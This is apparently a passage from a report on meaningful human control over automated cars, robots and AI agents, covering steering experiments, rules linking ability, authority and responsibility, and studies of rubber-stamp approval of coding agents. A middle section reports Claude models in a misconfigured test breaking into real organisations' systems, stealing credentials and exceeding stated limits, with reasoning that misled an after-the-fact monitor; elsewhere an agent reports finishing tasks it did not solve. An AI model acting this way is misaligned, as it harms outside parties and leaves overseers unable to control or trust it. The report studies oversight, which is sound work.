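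After each automated run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three statements came from the representation property and said that the car understood the driver's intentions, that the driver understood the car's behaviour, and that the two worked towards the same goal. A statement about having sufficient control came from the authority property, and one about feeling responsible came from the traceability property. The other two concerned safety and trust. No statement covered the domain property, because both modes had the same moral operating domain. The study combined the ratings with behavioural data, following an earlier experiment with human–robot firefighting teams.

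George and colleagues compared the ratings with measurements of the driving, including reaction time and steering conflict (how strongly the driver and the automation turned the wheel against each other). Their statistical model gives a slope, β, for each pair of rating and measurement. A positive β means the rating rose with the measurement when the other measurements and the steering mode were held constant.

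The data confirmed only one of the fifteen predicted relations between ratings and driving. More steering conflict went with a weaker sense that the car understood the driver (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). The drivers' written comments support this result. Several complained of forces against their intentions, while light resistance and well-timed manoeuvres made drivers feel understood.

Slower reactions were associated with a stronger sense of control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In an exploratory analysis of shared control alone, more steering conflict was associated with a stronger sense of sufficient control (β = 0.39, p = 0.01).

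Within shared control, opposing forces on the wheel were associated with drivers feeling both less understood and more in control. This may be because pushing against the wheel and getting their way lets drivers feel that they are steering, evidence they don't get when the car anticipates their every move. If so, softening the guidance until it never opposes the driver would improve one part of the representation property, as drivers perceive it, but reduce their sense of control.

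The slow reactions may reflect complacency, because drivers who feel in control may relax and respond late. George and colleagues doubt this, since shared control produced both a stronger sense of control and faster reactions than traded control. But the β of 0.24 comes from a model that holds the steering mode constant, so it describes differences within a mode, and a difference between modes cannot rule out complacency. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. On either explanation, tuning a car until its drivers report the most control would be a mistake, because that might favour designs in which they react late.

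### Shared control did better on both properties

The comparison between the two modes, however, favors shared control. Drivers rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. They rated the two modes about equally on whether the car understood them. Under shared control, they also reacted faster, needed less peak force and kept a longer time margin to the motorcyclist.

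This is fairly good evidence against a general trade-off between understanding and control. Shared control improved the ratings for both properties and seems to have kept drivers more alert, presumably because they were constantly correcting the car. The difference in reaction times is harder to interpret because the researchers marked the driver's response by the start of steering conflict in one mode and by the change of authority in the other. The margin to the motorcyclist was defined the same way in both modes, so it is more reliable evidence that shared control was safer here.

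Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference between them. One driver commented that they felt less responsible when shared control forced a manoeuvre, and another when traded control left them nothing to do. A third felt more responsible because the system was new and seemed untrustworthy. This is only one person's remark, but it illustrates the difficulty, since a designer who removes every reason for distrust may also remove a reason to pay attention.

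### How much the experiment can support

The sample was small, with twenty-four people of similar backgrounds. The confirmed link between steering conflict and feeling understood is the strongest result because, unlike the result on reaction time, it would remain significant even after a strict correction for fifteen tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.003.

The link between conflict and felt control is weaker still. Comparing seven ratings with nine measurements in each of two modes gives 126 possible tests, and about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance if no real relations existed. George and colleagues report eight within-mode results, without correcting for the number of tests. They present such findings as ideas for future experiments and consider their main contribution to be the evaluation method, which they set out in six steps for others to use.

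The ratings also measure perceived rather than actual control. Drivers can feel in control of a car they could not stop in time, and a single question about control does not measure their workload or awareness of the traffic.

The car's "understanding" of the drivers was even less real, because the controller followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings and never adapted to them. It had no representation of the drivers that could be right or wrong, but they could still feel understood when its path and timing happened to suit them. A manufacturer could therefore raise this rating by adjusting the steering forces, without doing anything to meet the representation property.

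The experiment probably also understates complacency. Its drivers knew that failures were possible and met one in every automated run. Each run lasted less than two minutes, whereas a commuter may go months without a failure.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026), another simulator study of silent failures, tested interfaces meant to make drivers more aware of what is about to happen. Its statistical models suggest that these interfaces can affect takeovers indirectly, through drivers' awareness of the situation. This supports using displays that direct drivers' attention to the road rather than ones that reassure them about the car.

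### When both sides are wrong

An operator and a system can have compatible representations that are both false. If a car's sensors miss a motorcyclist and its screen shows an empty lane, a driver who trusts the screen will share the car's false representation. The representation property requires representations to be "appropriate" as well as compatible, but compatibility is much easier to test. A designer can test it by comparing the two representations, whereas checking their truth requires independent information about the world.

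A series of incidents at the AI company Anthropic began with a false representation of this kind. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built them knew. People and models therefore started with the same false description of the environment. The models then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

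The July report concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now attributes their behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task.

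In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

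Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. By then the model had a correct representation of its environment but was wrong about what it had permission to do. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third, unreleased model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and later realised its mistake and stopped.

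An explicit operating domain might have limited the damage, since none of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. But written limits are not always enough. In a later simulated test that could be solved only by exceeding the stated limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

The models' written reasoning could also mislead the systems that checked it. Anthropic found that one new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught this behaviour reliably. The first result resembles the experiments on explanations, in which plausible explanations led people to accept wrong answers.

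An operator's agreement with a system is therefore a useful check only if the operator's information comes from a source other than the system. In the cybersecurity tests, that meant trying the network connections before starting instead of relying on the description of the environment. A driver can look at the road before looking at the screen, and a recruiter can watch part of an interview before seeing the score.

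## Matching authority to ability while keeping someone responsible

Having information from a source other than the system is one part of an operator's ability. That ability must also be in proportion to the operator's authority and responsibility, under the rule that the Delft group adopted for the authority property:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

It is unwise to give people control they cannot exercise, and unfair to blame them for something they had neither the permission nor the means to change. The rule therefore limits how much responsibility a person can bear. But the traceability property requires somebody to bear responsibility, so the two conflict when nobody involved is able enough.

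### A reversed line in the 2022 paper

When they introduce the authority property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues correctly say that authority should not exceed ability, but their practical advice starts from the opposite premise, that "authority should not be smaller than ability". This wording appears in both the preprint and the published article. If both rules held, authority would have to equal ability exactly, and an employer who trained a recruiter would have to widen the recruiter's powers to match.

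This is almost certainly a slip. The same passage tells designers to measure what people and machines can do, then check that the authority given to each is consistent with those abilities. That advice only makes sense under the original rule. Anyone working from the practical advice alone would need to reverse the line.

The reversed version resembles a real complaint. Able people often want authority to match their ability, and in large organisations the specialists who know how things work often have less authority than their managers. The original rule addresses this mismatch by limiting responsibility rather than extending authority. A recruiter who notices that a stammer has lowered an applicant's score, but cannot change the score, has ability without authority and so should not be held responsible for the result.

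### An operator with too little ability

Suppose, on an invented scale, that 1.0 is all the ability needed to control a car in some situation. The operator's ability is 0.4, but the designers have given them full authority (1.0) and full responsibility (1.0). This breaks the rule because the operator's ability is lower than their authority and responsibility. The designers can raise ability to 1.0, cut authority and responsibility to 0.4, or set all three to a value in between, such as 0.7. Cutting responsibility alone would be fairer to the operator, but someone with an ability of 0.4 could still override a car that may be coping better.

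If an operator's responsibility falls to 0.4, possibly nobody has to carry the other 0.6, because responsibility need not add up to a fixed total. The car's designer could bear 0.3 or 0.9 without any change to the operator's 0.4. Two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully responsible, and when a driver faints without any warning, perhaps nobody is. Damages are different because the victim should be paid only once. Courts often divide them into percentages that add up to 100, which makes it easy to assume that blame divides the same way.

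Under this arithmetic, nobody has to take over the missing 0.6, but the traceability property still requires a responsible person. Suppose a serious injury calls for someone whose responsibility is at least 0.8, and the operator's ability is 0.4, the designer's 0.5 and the fleet manager's 0.6. None of them can bear 0.8 without breaking the rule. Adding the three figures to get 1.5 doesn't help, because the injury calls for one person at 0.8, and each of the three still has a partial excuse. Following the rule leaves a responsibility gap, and closing the gap means blaming someone beyond their ability. The only ways to avoid both are to raise somebody's ability to 0.8 or to keep the system out of that situation.

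### Ability changes faster than authority

A single figure for an operator's ability doesn't show how much it varies. Designers usually fix the operator's authority in advance, but the same driver might have an ability of 0.9 on a clear road and 0.1 when a warning comes one second before a crash. Similarly, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out, an employer who receives a hiring system's assessments only after the selection has ended has no control over it. Skill at judging applicants would not help. The rule therefore has to hold in each situation, not just on average.

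HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, let authority change with ability. When a car's sensors degraded, its most automated mode became unavailable. In an emergency that left the driver no time to react, the car could take full control by itself, but the driver could still override it. The designers knew that this broke the rule that authority should match ability, and accepted it because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

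Inagaki and Sheridan, engineers who study human–machine systems, question the principle behind such laws. They argue that whether a human must have final authority over automation depends on the context, since human capabilities are limited and authority is linked to responsibility. Their view fits the rule better than an unconditional override does. But a car can also misidentify an emergency, as the flight computers did when they pitched the Qantas aircraft down, and an override is then the driver's only protection. Removing it seems reasonable only where designers have good evidence that drivers would misuse it more often than they would need it.

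### Training, and the skill that automation takes away

Training is attractive because it could improve an operator's ability without changing their authority or responsibility. However, it mainly improves skill, and ability also depends on information, time and tools. If ability is only as high as the lowest of these, an operator with 0.6 for skill, 0.8 for information and 0.4 for time has an ability of 0.4. A course that raises skill to 0.9 leaves ability at 0.4, but an earlier warning might raise it by giving the operator more time.

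Skill also fades without use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that drivers who rarely take part in driving may lose both their skill and their awareness of the traffic. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the more general point that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. As automation improves, the operator gets less practice and is left with the cases the machine could not handle. A car may therefore become safer overall while its driver becomes less able to deal with the remaining dangers.

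A decline in driving skill is a problem for the authority property because it is hard to see. The driver has the same licence, steering wheel and legal duties as before, but a driving test passed ten years ago is poor evidence that they can take over today. Regular manual driving or simulator practice would probably slow the decline, but it would also remove some of the convenience people bought the automation for.

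Drivers may also use up the safety margin that automation gives them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who speed when the car helps with the steering, which leaves them less able to keep the car within its moral operating domain. They suggest that the car could then draw the driver's attention back to supervising or move to a fallback state. They consider shared control promising for balancing ability and authority. It might also help drivers stay in practice, because drivers keep steering throughout.

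### Moving responsibility to designers and managers

If the operator cannot be given enough ability, responsibility can move to people who had more time to think. The tracing condition has always allowed this, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues name engineers, designers and managers among the people who may be responsible. In their hiring case, the employer chooses the passing score and could test the software for weeks before using it, while a recruiter may see only the resulting list. Holding the employer responsible therefore fits the rule much better than blaming the recruiter. The fit is still imperfect because this employer receives no explanation of the scores either, so an employer who wants the authority to use such software should first insist on the means to understand it.

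The main objection is that designers and managers act in advance. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) distinguish direct control, where people respond to events as they happen, from indirect control, exercised beforehand through rules, training or software. The results of indirect control become harder to foresee as more time passes and situations become more complex. They argue that most people would eventually stop calling it meaningful control.

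One remedy they discuss is an informed decision to use a system only in certain areas. A narrower moral operating domain gives designers fewer situations to foresee, so they are better able to answer for what happens inside it. Here the domain property helps the authority property, but a narrow domain also means the system hands control to the operator more often, and the operator's lack of ability was the original problem.

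Moving responsibility upwards can also recreate the mismatch inside a company, if a manager approves a release that only the engineers understand. The company could give the engineers a veto, or give the manager enough time and independent advice to understand the decision. Neither step completely excuses the operator. People with the ability and authority to prevent a harm often acquire some responsibility for preventing it, just as people may blame a bystander who could easily have helped but didn't. An operator with an ability of 0.4 may still be to blame for ignoring a clear warning.

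### The moral crumple zone

The easiest solution in theory is to keep an operator at the controls and call that person responsible. M. C. Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's metaphor a person takes the damage and protects the technology. Flemisch and colleagues describe this as a situation where people are accountable for a machine that they lack the ability to control.

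Flemisch and colleagues also describe an "unsafe valley" between partial automation, which drivers must watch constantly, and conditional automation, which can do more of the driving without them. Their example is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates but still requires the driver's full attention for the whole journey. Drivers find it harder to sustain that attention as the system performs better, but they remain just as responsible for doing so. The valley and the crumple zone both arise when designers increase what the machine does without checking whether the operator can still do what the system requires.

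A nominal operator can appear to satisfy the traceability property well. A signed form acknowledging responsibility provides a forward link, and a log of who was on duty provides a backward link. The operator may also sincerely feel responsible, as the drivers in the Delft steering experiment did in both modes. None of this shows that the operator could have prevented the harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly reject using operators as scapegoats, and the authority property rules it out.

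This practice may keep operators careful through the threat of blame, but only within the limits of their ability, because fear of punishment does not shorten anyone's reaction time. It also gives victims somebody to turn to, but compensating them does not require a culprit, since the manufacturer or its insurer can agree in advance to pay. That would still leave the traceability property unmet, but openly admitting this is better than meeting the property by naming a person who could have done nothing. An investigator can usefully ask what the operator could have done differently with the information on display and the seconds available.

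### Reviewers of AI coding agents

Software companies face the same problem with AI coding agents, which write and change programs with little supervision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises companies to "assign responsibility only where control exists", which is nearly the same rule in everyday language. A typical reviewer sees a short list of changes and a message that the tests have passed. In a large codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the reviewer may never see the riskiest decisions unless other software records them. Even an experienced programmer can therefore review poorly for lack of information, which more training would not fix.

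Jarmak also distinguishes an advisory review, where the system records a rejection but can still carry out the change, from an effective gate, where a rejection alters what can happen next. On the invented scale, an advisory reviewer might have an ability of 0.8 and an authority of nearly zero. Making that person responsible for the change would break the second half of the rule.

The agents also need limits of their own. Jarmak's scheme widens an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, and success in one class does not count as evidence for another. Some human approval remains compulsory however well the agent performs. This caution is sensible because an agent's readiness to act is a poor guide to its ability. In a set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak reports, one model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of its tasks.

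### When operator and robot can both take control

Since ability varies from moment to moment, an obvious remedy is to shift authority with it, so that the machine takes over when the operator struggles and the operator takes over when the machine does. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) tested this in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, using robots of the kind that search damaged buildings. At any moment, either the operator drove the robot by joypad or the robot drove itself. In the "mixed-initiative" version, both the operator and the control software could switch between the two modes.

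The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an idealised planner, which assumed no obstacles or sensor noise, would have chosen. It then smoothed the shortfall over time:

*E*ₜ = 0.06*e*ₜ + 0.94*E*ₜ₋₁

Here *e*ₜ is the latest shortfall and *E*ₜ the running average, so one bad reading barely changes the average but a lasting delay raises it. When the average reached about 0.07 metres per second, the software switched control to the other party, unless the robot was reversing, because then someone was probably trying to free it. Chiou and colleagues chose these values by matching the software's switches to those that people had made in an earlier study.

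In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. Sensor noise hampered the robot's own navigation in some places, and a puzzle distracted the operator in others. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search offices in a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. The table gives the averages, including participants' ratings of their workload on a 100-point scale.

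| Experiment | Who could switch control | Time (seconds) | Switches | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator only | 418.5 | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Simulated robot | Software only | 392.3 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Simulated robot | Both | 374.2 | 13.6 | 33.2 |
| Real robot | Nobody (operator always drove) | 366.3 | – | 38.9 |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Real robot | Both | 349.5 | 15.1 | 29.9 |

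In the simulation, people finished fastest when both the operator and the software could switch. Part of the advantage over operator-only switching may come from practice, because the operator-only figures date from seven months earlier, when the same people had driven the same course. The comparison with software-only switching is fairer, since participants did both in the same experiment and in varying order. Letting the operator switch as well saved about 18 seconds but made the task feel harder. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". That is a benefit of shared authority, but it might also lead operators to stop supervising.

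The advantage did not carry over to the real robot. Runs took about 22 seconds longer on average when both sides could switch than when only the operator could, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the result mainly to a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled through a gap that an unexpected box had narrowed. The software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back to finish what they were doing. The software paused for a couple of seconds after every switch, but this was too short to prevent the conflict. Participants said the software sometimes took over sensibly, but also that it was intrusive and kept them from driving freely.

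The switch counts fit this account. When both could switch, the software made 3.4 switches per run and the operators made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only the operators could switch. Those 2.6 extra switches look like operators taking back control of the robot, although averages cannot prove it. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer (*r* = 0.68). That could mean the conflict wasted time, or that the software stepped in more often for people who were already slow.

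The software treated progress towards the goal as ability. An operator who stops to read a sign makes no progress but is doing what the search requires, so taking control away at that moment gives authority to the less able party. Chiou and colleagues had designed the software assuming that whoever received control could correct the problem and that the operator would be willing to give up control. They conclude that such software needs to take better account of context. For example, a robot can show the same shortfall in progress when it stands idle while its operator is busy elsewhere as when its operator is working it out of a corner, but it needs a takeover only in the first case.

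Until software can tell such cases apart, designers can separate the authority to drive from the authority to decide who drives. The HAVEit cars could normally only propose a change in who had control. They could take more control without asking if an emergency required braking, or if the driver had ignored a series of increasingly urgent alarms. When a car handed control back, it kept driving until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. The designers considered this more urgent than preventing the driver and car from fighting over control, which mostly annoys the driver, because a car that nobody is driving may crash.

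## Tracing actions to people when control is shared or delegated

When an operator and a robot take turns at the controls, a timestamp for each switch usually shows who was in charge. Timestamps help much less when both steer at once, or when a person approves an AI agent's actions without reading them. Designers often choose these arrangements so that people can still act, which serves the authority property, but they make it harder to establish the links that the traceability property requires.

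### Building forward and backward links

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend tools such as the value hierarchy, which breaks a broad moral notion into properties the system should have, and then into concrete design requirements. In an invented example for hiring software, treating applicants fairly might mean basing scores only on job-related performance, which would require the software to ignore pauses and repeated sounds. The hierarchy gives a forward link because an engineer who wants to drop that requirement can see which value it protects. It also gives a backward link because an investigator who finds that a stammer lowered an applicant's score can follow the documents back to the engineer's decision.

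Decision logs strengthen the backward link, while explanations from the running system help mainly with the forward link, because they show people what their decisions involve. A named approval adds a record of who accepted a particular piece of work and, ideally, what that person checked.

The Delft group concedes that such links may demand more than the original tracing condition, which a small team that understands its car could meet without keeping notes. The links also don't guarantee that the condition is met. A company may log every decision its staff make even though none of them understand the system, and an investigator will then find names but nobody with the understanding that tracing requires. Logs can also be too large to use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that a million machine-readable justifications are no basis for inspection if no human can read them,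 even if every one is correct.

### Two torques on one wheel

For the authority property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend shared control, in which authority belongs to neither the human nor the AI alone. They also want the human decisions behind any outcome to be "readily identifiable", which is their traceability property, but shared control makes those decisions much harder to identify. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) quotes a definition of shared control in which either party could do the task alone under ideal circumstances, so the result alone isn't enough to tell who produced it.

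In an invented example of the difficulty, a driver pushes the steering wheel left with 1.0 newton metre (Nm) while the automation pushes it right with 1.4 Nm. Friction and road forces aside, the wheel turns right and the car hits a parked van.

| Case | Driver | Automation | Net torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | +1.0 Nm | −1.4 Nm | −0.4 Nm (right) |
| Without the driver's torque | 0 | −1.4 Nm | −1.4 Nm (right) |
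| Without the automation's torque | +1.0 Nm | 0 | +1.0 Nm (left) |

The wheel would have turned right even harder without the driver, and would have turned left without the automation. So the automation determined the direction, and the driver only softened the turn. A record of the wheel's movement alone would not show this, because the wheel would have moved the same way if the driver had pushed right with 0.4 Nm while the automation did nothing. Recording both torques would distinguish the two cases. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) plots the human's torque, the automation's torque and the sensor's reading separately, so this is feasible, at least in research.

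Even a complete record leaves many questions unanswered. The table compares the driver's push with no push, but a push of more than 1.4 Nm would have turned the wheel left, so the driver could have prevented the crash if they had noticed the danger in time. Subtracting a party's torque also does not show what would have happened without that party, since the driver may have pushed left only because the car was pulling right.

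The torques also don't show who was right. If there had been an oncoming lorry on the left and no van, the same three torques would mean that the automation had saved a drowsy driver. The record may also omit the human decision that matters most. If an engineer had capped the automation at 0.8 Nm, the driver's torque would have exceeded the automation's by 0.2 Nm. A useful backward link would lead from the −1.4 Nm to whoever set the cap and their reasons for setting it.

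This shows that shared control and traceability are compatible in principle, since the property requires identifiable human decisions rather than a single person in charge. But an investigator has to reconstruct at least two decisions, the driver's and the engineer's, and judge how they interacted, which makes it harder to trace the action "readily", as the property requires.

### Many contributors to one outcome

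Removing one contribution at a time works badly when several people contribute to the same outcome. If ten managers approve a faulty product and the company's rules require only one approval, removing any single approval changes nothing, so by this test nobody made a difference. Ethicists call this general difficulty the problem of many hands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a "problem of many things", because sensors, processors and several AI agents may also influence one another.

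Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an earlier measure that handles such cases. It gives each contributor a causal responsibility of

1/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would make this person's action decisive. Each of the ten managers becomes decisive only if the other nine withhold approval, so *N* = 9 and each scores 0.1. If the rules required all ten approvals, any manager could have stopped the product alone. *N* would then be 0, and everyone would score 1. The approval rule therefore matters more to this score than the number of signatures. A company that wants its signatures to carry responsibility should give each signatory a veto, although that also lets any one of them block a good product.

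Douer and Meyer think this measure has limited value for designing automated systems, because it applies to one known set of actions after the event. They propose one that averages over many future events. It uses Shannon's entropy, *H*, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Human causal responsibility for an outcome *Z* is the share of its uncertainty that remains once everything about the automation's processing is known:

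Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | automation) / *H*(*Z*)

Suppose hiring software recommends half of all applicants, and a recruiter follows its advice 90% of the time, whether or not it recommends the applicant. Before anyone sees the recommendation, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the recruiter's responsibility is 0.47. A recruiter who follows the software 99% of the time scores 0.08, and one who always follows it scores 0.

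The model assumes that the system adds no random noise, so all remaining uncertainty comes from the human. It also assumes that the relevant probabilities are known, constant, and can be learned from long observation. Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies targets but leaves the decision to engage to an operator. They concluded that people's share of responsibility is often low even when they perform major functions, and that policies of keeping a human in the loop can therefore be misleading.

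The measure is useful for comparing designs, but it quantifies influence, not judgment. A recruiter who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum, while one who reads every application carefully but always reaches the software's conclusion scores 0, the same as one who never reads any. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the approach promising for building forward and backward links, but say its simplifying assumptions need work before it fits realistic settings.

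People can owe an explanation before anyone has settled causation or blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls this strict moral answerability. Those who deploy an agent must account for harms that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. They may reply that the conduct was justified, or wrong but excusable. The supplier may also be fully answerable for the same harm. In the steering example, the van's owner could ask the carmaker to explain the 1.4 Nm without first proving negligence. But the account covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, and leaves open how to treat several people who share the oversight.

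### Systems that adapt to their users

Adapting to a person is a natural way to improve the representation property, but it breaks the assumption that probabilities stay the same and complicates the backward link. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* simulates adaptive steering in which the automation estimates how stiffly the driver is holding the wheel. The automation yields authority if the driver stiffens and takes it back if the driver relaxes.

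This probably suits drivers, because a firm grip is often a sign that they want to steer. But the engineer in the earlier example now chooses a rule for adjusting the torque instead of the torque itself, and the 1.4 Nm depends on that rule, the driver's grip a moment before, and the software's estimate of that grip. Drivers who relax their arms may hand over authority without knowing it. Their action then helped cause the outcome, but there is no forward link because they were not aware of deciding anything.

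Actions become even harder to trace to a person when software learns over months. Some proposed permission systems for AI agents predict what a user would allow from the user's past decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If such a system learns to delete files without asking, an investigator may trace a lost archive to two hundred hurried approvals, none of which was a decision to permit deletions in general. Designers can reduce this problem by saving each version of the learned settings and asking the user to confirm any new standing permission, though each confirmation adds another prompt that the user may approve without thinking.

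### Approval without scrutiny

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't checking the prompts, since most requests are probably harmless. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

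An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain if people were reading each prompt.

Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describe similar habits. Of the 203 respondents, about 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. This was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems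 with agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%), perhaps because they rely on agents more, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most had little to trace an action back with.

Evidence from reviews of finished code is more mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the study did not measure code quality, and if the agents had improved, it would be sensible to approve more and comment less.

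Other evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes merged without review fell steadily, though projects still merged agents' changes faster than people's. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded human review. Maintainers may have looked at them without leaving a comment, but then the backward link is missing even though someone judged the change.

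A signature can also record a decision that the signer lacked the information to make. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a prompt to run a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. The person who approves it has seen the command but not its effects. The log then records as responsible someone who had the authority to approve the script but not the information to judge it, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

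Clearer prompts don't fully solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language. People who decided on each action separately let about 40% of the seven through. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, let about 60% through.

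Of the 140 rules written in advance, 114 told the assistant to ask, and people then mostly said yes. Advance rules seem ideal as a forward link because the user considers the stakes before anything happens, but most of these rules left that decision until the assistant asked. Users explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Participants reported high control under all the designs. Some of the approvals may have been genuine judgments, since nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a reasonable person might welcome, but these can't be distinguished from careless approvals in the log.

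### Records that people have time to read

A better record can improve the judgment of the person who signs off on an action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, with 80 people and 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The file name and recipient look fine, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request to that earlier step.

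| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence linked to its causes | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

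Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Linking the facts seems to have saved about five seconds and further reduced unsafe approvals, though the data are also compatible with no further reduction. Reviewers with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as those with the short description. At these median times, reviewing a hundred requests a day would take about 55 minutes instead of 27.

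Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, start from the time people need. Their scheme for research teams that use AI divides the work into bounded units, each with a record of what a researcher asked for, what the agent chose, what somebody checked and who accepted it. Whoever accepts a unit becomes accountable for it, and work that nobody has accepted stays visibly unaccepted. The team can then take up the work as fast as its members can attend to it, rather than at the agent's pace.

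This addresses the problem of empty signatures well, because it gives a tired reviewer an honest alternative to clicking "approve". It slows the work whenever the agent is faster than its reviewers. If an agent finishes 60 units a day and a researcher can properly check 36, the backlog grows by 24 units a day until the team adds reviewers, slows the agent or lowers its standards. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have not yet tested whether the scheme improves research. They also let teams delegate acceptance to an agent or an automatic process while a researcher stays accountable, which could bring back empty signatures in another form.

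Teams can reduce the burden of approvals by asking for fewer and more important ones. Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people engage more when a decision is large enough to merit thought. A person could approve the plan and leave routine commands to an automated check, with a log that records which of the two allowed each action. If only the check allowed a command, the backward link would lead to the people who configured the check and chose to rely on it, not to an operator who never saw the command.

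## What the properties cost in performance

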